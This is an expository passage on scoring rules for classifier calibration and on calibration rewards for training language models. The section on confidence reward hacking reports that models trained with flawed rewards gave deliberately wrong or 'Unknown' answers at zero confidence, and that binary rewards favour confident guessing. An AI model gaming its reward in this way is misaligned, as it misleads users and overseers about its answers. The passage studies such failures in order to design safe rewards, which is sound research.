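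The method lowered log loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and by 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, but it made almost no difference on SVHN. The gains were clearly larger than the variation between runs only on CIFAR-100, where accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the gain came from better probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1% and the Wide ResNet's from 95.9% to 96.3%. Choosing by accuracy did nearly as well as the method on CIFAR-10, less well on CIFAR-100, and worse than plain log loss on SVHN.

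In the second test, Berta and colleagues trained XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets, with 30 random settings for each model. They used the recalibrated loss to choose both the settings and the epoch. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, this usually gave a lower test log loss than choosing by plain log loss, and the largest reductions were much bigger than the largest increases. It often improved accuracy and AUC too. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the advantage became visible at around 10,000 cases, of which about 1,600 were used for validation.

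The scores reached their best values in an order that matches the pattern Guo and colleagues saw. On average, log loss was best at the earliest epoch, log loss after temperature scaling at a later one, and accuracy at a late one. But the separation part doesn't always improve for longer than the calibration part. Berta and colleagues found that the order depends on the data in their theory of logistic regression, which uses the strength of a penalty on large weights in place of the epoch. Calibration is best first, as with images, if most features are about equally informative, while separation is best first if only a few of many features are informative. Choosing by recalibrated loss lowered log loss by 2% in their main example and by up to 25% in the most favourable settings.

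The method looks for the lowest recalibrated loss on the validation set, so it can't do worse than plain log loss there. Whether the gain carries over to new cases depends on the size of that set, since recalibration gives a confidence of 1 to a model that happens to get every held-out case right. To prevent this, Berta and colleagues mix the recalibrated probabilities with a small share of equal probabilities for all classes, $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ held-out cases. Suppose the previous section's classifier, with a true accuracy of 99%, gets all 100 held-out cases right. With two classes, its confidence is then 0.995, and its expected log loss on new cases is 0.058, compared with 0.056 for a perfectly calibrated version and infinity without the safeguard.

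### Rankings that change after recalibration

The same problem affects comparisons between fully trained networks. Guo and colleagues tested five networks on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 and measured calibration with the *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Network | Error rate | Expected calibration error | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling |
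|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 24.91% | 12.67% | 1.116 | 0.861 |
| DenseNet-40 | 26.45% | 10.37% | 1.013 | 0.903 |
| ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 28.00% | 15.00% | 1.343 | 1.057 |
| LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 1.664 | 1.656 |

Before temperature scaling, DenseNet has the best log loss, although it misclassified 154 more images than the ResNet with stochastic depth. The Wide ResNet also has a better log loss than the plain ResNet, which made 17 fewer mistakes, a difference that could easily be chance. After temperature scaling, log loss and error rate rank the networks in the same order. For the same five networks on CIFAR-10, DenseNet again has the best log loss before scaling, and the two rankings again match afterward, though the error counts of DenseNet and the ResNet with stochastic depth differ by only 27 images.

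Here log loss ranked an over-confident network above a more accurate one, but only because the more accurate one was even more over-confident. The previous section described how this can also happen when the more accurate model is under-confident, but these results contain no such case. In both CIFAR-100 reversals, the network with the worse log loss was a 110-layer ResNet, the design that Guo and colleagues present as their example of over-confidence.

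The breast cancer comparison by Flores and colleagues in the fifth section is a milder case. XGBoost had a lower AUC than the two logistic regressions but also a slightly lower log loss, which suggests that it was better calibrated. However, the difference in log loss was only 0.001, which is too small to decide between the models without an error estimate.

Ashukha and colleagues averaged the predictions of several ResNets on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tried also averaging over altered copies of each test image. Using the altered copies worsened the log loss before temperature scaling but improved it afterward, so comparing only the raw scores would have hidden the benefit.

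They also compared ordinary networks with several Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible settings of the weights to improve their probabilities. After temperature scaling, the Bayesian networks' advantage shrank, and ordinary networks matched them in most of the cases examined on three network designs. Across all the models, the correlation between log score and accuracy was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it. Recalibrated log loss is therefore a fairer way to compare networks, but on these image datasets it also provided less information beyond accuracy.

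### Should calibration count?

Ferrer and Ramos would judge a system's probabilities by expected proper loss alone. They object to the common practice of reporting calibration error next to accuracy, because the two can rank systems differently, with no rule for which to follow. For example, LeNet has less than half the calibration error of the ResNet with stochastic depth but almost twice the error rate. The ResNet is better by log loss, 1.116 to 1.664, despite its poor calibration.

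Ashukha and colleagues would also use log loss, but only after temperature scaling. They treat a model and its recalibration as one system and don't want to penalise a model for a fault that fitting one number, the temperature, can fix.

The raw proper loss shows which system gives better probabilities when used as is, and the recalibrated loss shows which would do so after fitting a temperature. On CIFAR-100, a developer who can't change the networks' outputs should choose DenseNet, which has a log loss of 1.013 against 1.116 for the ResNet with stochastic depth. A developer with a few thousand spare labelled images for fitting a temperature should choose the ResNet, whose recalibrated loss is 0.861 against DenseNet's 0.903.

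The two rules give the same result more often than the dispute suggests. Ferrer and Ramos favour recalibrating during development, and once recalibration is part of the system, their rule also scores the recalibrated outputs. The dispute then concerns only systems that nobody will recalibrate and research papers that compare training methods without saying how people will use the results.

The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a new method seems to work. If a new training loss lowers raw log loss but not log loss after recalibration, temperature scaling would have given the same improvement. The new loss is still useful to people who won't recalibrate, but it doesn't separate the classes better. Reporting both numbers distinguishes the two kinds of improvement and adds little work, since fitting a temperature takes a fraction of a second.

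A different recalibration method could change the ranking, because a single temperature leaves some miscalibration in place. The recalibrated score is also reliable only if new cases resemble those used to fit the temperature. Mukhoti and colleagues cite work from 2019 showing that temperature scaling doesn't calibrate a model when the data change. A hospital that buys a network because of its recalibrated score at another hospital needs its own labelled cases to check whether the temperature still fits its patients.

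## The same scores as training rewards for language models

An image classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model can write any answer to a question and states a confidence only in the answer it wrote. Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together. The model attempts each question several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts like those with higher rewards more frequent.

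Let $c$ be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The program pays $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$E(c,p)=p\,f(c)+(1-p)\,g(c).$$

This resembles the forecasting problem from the second section, except that a language model can lower $p$ to almost zero by writing something absurd, whereas a forecaster can't change the chance of rain.

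*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a model without that freedom, which gives a probability to each option on a list that the user supplies. The developers trained it on the sum of log loss and the Brier score, and both scores work there as they do for any classifier. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can't lower its confidence in one option without raising it in another.

### Paying only for right answers

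The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p$ whatever confidence the model states, so this reward does not train the model to express doubt.

This reward also favours guessing over "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Saying "I don't know" always earns 0, but at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so its expected reward is above 0. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected reward of 1/365. When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

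The same argument applies to the tests developers use to compare finished models. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests graded answers only as right or wrong. A follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. Of the two, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

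Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering is worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>t.$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold $t$ is 0.75. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

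They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this check lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so anyone choosing by accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for errors, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated the scoring, the check helped with and without a penalty. Without one, the model used the check to pick the better of its two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the penalty, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

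### Why log loss alone pays for wrong answers

A penalty with one threshold draws a line between answering and abstaining, but it doesn't ask the model for a probability. The obvious way to get one is a strictly proper score. With the log reward, a right answer earns $\ln c$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-c)$. For any given answer, the best confidence is the honest one, $c=p$, and the expected reward is then

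$$p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This expected reward is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and lowest, at −0.693, when $p$ is 0.5. An answer that is certain to be wrong therefore earns as much as one that is certain to be right, provided the model's confidence matches. If the model can answer a question with a 90% chance of being right, a real attempt reported with 0.9 confidence earns −0.325 on average. Writing gibberish with a confidence of 0.01 earns ln 0.99 ≈ −0.01. Propriety guarantees that reporting the true probability is the best strategy for a given event, but here the model can replace a hard event with a trivial one.

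The Brier score fails in the same way, since its honest expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is also 0 at both ends.

The natural fix is to add 1 to the reward for a right answer. The table gives an honest model's expected reward for several values of $p$. "Log" and "Brier" denote rewards, which are the negatives of the losses.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Log only | Correctness + log | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + Brier |
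|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.61 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.33 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the reward is correctness plus the log score, an honest attempt at a question with a 20% chance of success gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence near 0, gets about 0. The honest attempt gets a higher average reward only when its chance of success is above about 65%. Replacing the log score with twice the Brier score leaves the same flaw, with a threshold of 50%.

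### Why correctness plus the Brier score works

In the last column the reward rises all the way. If the model states $c$ for an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The second term is largest, at zero, when $c=p$, so the model should state its true chance of being right. The sum is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved both properties in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and proposed this sum as a training reward, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

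The incentive to try is weak on very hard questions. If the model has a 5% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.0025 on average, a twentieth of what it would earn under the correctness-only reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs of text, and answering it requires combining information from two of them. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The AUC in the table measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The separate classifier is a second copy of the base model, trained on log loss to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

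| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The second row shows the scores the model would get if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. It would be wrong on 37% of the questions, so its calibration error and Brier score would both be 0.37. Its AUC would be 0.50.

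Most of the improvement in the Brier score comes from better calibration. Replacing every stated confidence with 63% would have lowered the score from 0.37 to 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.23, and the trained model reached 0.21. The AUC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, though far from perfectly.

On mathematics problems, accuracy was again almost the same with the two rewards (72.9% and 72.7%), and adding the Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier did as well on calibration and better on AUC, 0.78 against 0.67. But it requires a second large model, and it did worse on six datasets not used in the HotpotQA training. Its calibration error there was 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the model trained on correctness plus Brier and 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. An error of 0.21 is still large, and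 Damani and colleagues report that their model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Part of the gain comes from the prompt, which tells the model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a number. When the model trained only on correctness was given the same prompt, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward.

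### Log loss when the answer is fixed

Log loss works as a reward if the model can't change its answer to suit the score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by splitting each attempt into two steps. The model first writes its answer. That answer is then treated as part of the question, and the model states its confidence from 0 to 10. Only the second step earns a reward, the clipped log score, so the model gains nothing by writing a worse answer on purpose.

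Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Before this training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| After training | 63.1% | 0.023 | 0.859 |

A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations reached a slightly lower calibration error, 0.019, but a lower AUC of 0.817. The trained model's calibration error also fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions that it hadn't trained on. On common-sense questions, the AUC improved but the calibration error didn't.

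Damani and colleagues object that rewards for calibration alone can harm accuracy, and one of their examples is this method, under the name of an earlier version. The objection is sound for a reward that also trains the answer, but this one trains only the confidence, and accuracy on TriviaQA didn't change. Accuracy can still drift because the same weights produce the answer and the confidence. In a test on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, it was 1.7 percentage points lower after training. The main drawback of training only the confidence is that the model doesn't learn to answer better, so developers have to train that separately.

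### Which rewards leave no reason to answer wrongly

Tan and colleagues worked out which pairs $f$ and $g$ are safe when training rewards the answer and the confidence together. With an unsafe pair, a model can earn more reward by giving a wrong answer with low confidence, which they call *confidence reward hacking*. The model need not intend this, since training reinforces whatever earns more reward.

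Their condition follows from the expected reward of an honest model, $pf(p)+(1-p)g(p)$. Its slope in $p$ is

$$f(p)-g(p)+\bigl[p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)\bigr].$$

The bracket is zero for any proper reward, because the expected reward is flat at its maximum, where $c=p$. A better chance of being right therefore raises the expected reward whenever $f(p)$ is above $g(p)$. Under a proper reward, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence grows, so it is enough to check that, at almost no confidence, a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one.

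When the reward is correctness plus the Brier score, a right answer and a wrong answer that are both given zero confidence each earn 0, so the right answer does not earn less than the wrong one. If the Brier score is counted twice, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. If the reward is correctness plus the log score, the right answer earns minus infinity.

Clipping the confidence can fix the log reward if the bonus for a right answer is large enough. If confidence cannot fall below 1/203, the log reward at that floor is ln 202 ≈ 5.3 lower for a right answer than for a wrong one, so a bonus of 5.3 for being right removes the flaw. Tan and colleagues kept the bonus at 1 and divided the log term by 5.3, which is equivalent. A lower floor requires a larger bonus, such as 6.9 for a floor of 0.001.

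The safe rewards can be understood through Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Suppose a model states a confidence of $c$ and takes many quizzes with these penalties, each with its own threshold $t$. It answers when the threshold is below $c$ and abstains otherwise. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the scores gives a safe reward, for any non-negative weights on the quizzes that keep the total finite. Weighting each quiz by $2(1-t)$ gives a total of $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is correctness plus Brier. A model with a confidence of 0 abstains everywhere and scores 0, and an honest attempt cannot lower the expected total below that. The log reward would need weights of $1/t$, which make the total infinite.

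Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit the flaw in practice by training Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with each reward. They used two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, and a version of HotpotQA with two source texts removed at random. The table shows the accuracy after training.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
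| Correctness only | 32.3% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Log only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + log divided by 5.3 | 31.4% | 40.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |

Training on either log loss or the Brier score alone wiped out the model's accuracy. The damage from the two flawed combinations depended on the dataset. On HotpotQA, training on correctness plus log loss left the model with about a third of its accuracy on easy questions and a tenth on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. By the end of training, some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

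A model can reasonably answer "Unknown" when it doesn't know, but the reward sets the threshold for giving up at 65%, a number nobody chose.

The theory doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. The model had about a one in three chance of answering a hard BigMath question correctly, so under correctness plus log it should have given up on most of them, but its accuracy fell by only five points. The formulas show which behaviour earns the highest reward, while training reinforces only behaviour that the model happens to try. Tan and colleagues leave open when models learn to exploit the reward. Their models had at most about four billion parameters, and Damani and colleagues suspect that larger ones exploit such rewards more.

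### Over-confident and under-confident rewards

Safe rewards can still differ in which mistakes about confidence they punish more. Log loss leans one way above a probability of 0.5 and the other way below it, but Tan and colleagues constructed rewards that lean the same way everywhere. For a proper reward, the penalty for stating $c$ when the truth is $p$ is

$$\int_p^c (x-p)\,v(x)\,dx,$$

where $v(x)$ is a weight that depends on the reward. If $v$ falls as $x$ rises, overstating costs less than understating by the same amount. If $v$ rises, understating costs less.

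The table lists five rewards from the over-confident end to the under-confident end, with the penalties for an answer whose true chance of being right is 0.7. The names follow Tan and colleagues, except that they call correctness plus Brier "Brier-1". The hybrid reward is $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

| Reward | Weight $v(x)$ | Penalty for stating 0.9 | Penalty for stating 0.5 |
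|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 3.95/(1 + 4x) | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness + Brier | 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 6.69/(5 − 4x) | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1/(1 − x) | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Correctness only comes first because it doesn't penalize exaggerated confidence at all. The number 4 in the over-confident reward is adjustable, and as it grows, that reward approaches correctness only. The hybrid's weight goes to infinity at 1, as log loss's does, so the hybrid severely penalizes false certainty. But unlike log loss's weight, the hybrid's stays finite at 0, so the model has no incentive to answer wrongly.

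The trained models mostly followed this order. Models trained on correctness only were the most over-confident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank along the order. On BigMath, the model was well calibrated when trained with either correctness plus Brier or the hybrid. Qwen 3 4B did not follow the order on DeepMath, which Tan and colleagues attribute to many answers in an invalid format.

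They also say that all the safe rewards gave about the same accuracy as correctness only. That holds for most of their results, but the small Qwen model got only 22.6% of the medium DeepMath questions right with the hybrid, compared with 39.4% with correctness only. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives little reward for attempting hard questions. A model that has a 40% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly earns 0.09 on average with the hybrid and 0.16 with correctness plus Brier. If so, a reward that guards strongly against over-confidence can lower accuracy even though it never rewards a wrong answer.

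### Ranking the answers

Someone who has a person check doubtful answers needs to know how many answers can go out unchecked. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) reports the largest share of answers that a confidence threshold can let through with at most 5% of those wrong. The correctness plus Brier reward did very badly on this measure. The table shows results on three mathematics datasets, with CARE as the paper's own method.

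| Training | Accuracy | Share accepted at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 73.7% | 33.6% |
| Correctness + Brier | 73.1% | 0.8% |
| CARE | 73.1% | 42.4% |

The accuracies confirm that adding the Brier score does no harm. The last column does not contradict the good calibration that Damani and colleagues found. Suppose a model gives its top confidence of 0.95 to 60 of 100 answers, and 55 of these are right. It is over-confident by only about three percentage points. But 8% of the 60 are wrong, and no threshold can separate them from the right ones, so the share accepted is zero. If ten of the 60 had got 0.94 instead, and four of the five mistakes were among those ten, the other 50 answers could have been accepted with an error rate of 2%.

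Rodriguez and Rohrbach blame rewards that judge each answer separately, because these push the confidence towards 1 after a right answer and towards 0 after a wrong one. This explanation is incomplete, because under a proper reward these pushes balance over many similar questions when the confidence equals $p$. The confidence should therefore end up at 0 or 1 only if the model can tell which answers are right. In practice, models do tend to repeat a few round numbers, and ties among the highest confidences are enough to ruin the measure.

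CARE compares answers with one another. It collects the model's answers to many questions, finds the confidence threshold that would keep errors within a chosen limit, and repeats this for several limits. A right answer earns more the further its confidence lies above each threshold, and a wrong answer earns more the further it lies below. Two further rewards encourage the model to spread out its confidences and avoid repeating values. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained on HotpotQA and tested on other datasets, the share of answers accepted was 23.6% with CARE and 12.3% with correctness plus Brier.

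The threshold reward, however, isn't proper. With the thresholds held fixed, the expected reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right rises with the stated confidence all the way to 1, as with the linear reward for rain forecasts. The measure itself, like AUC, depends only on the order of the confidences. A company that sends its least confident answers to a human reviewer can use these confidences directly, but a doctor who compares them with a cost ratio has to recalibrate them first.
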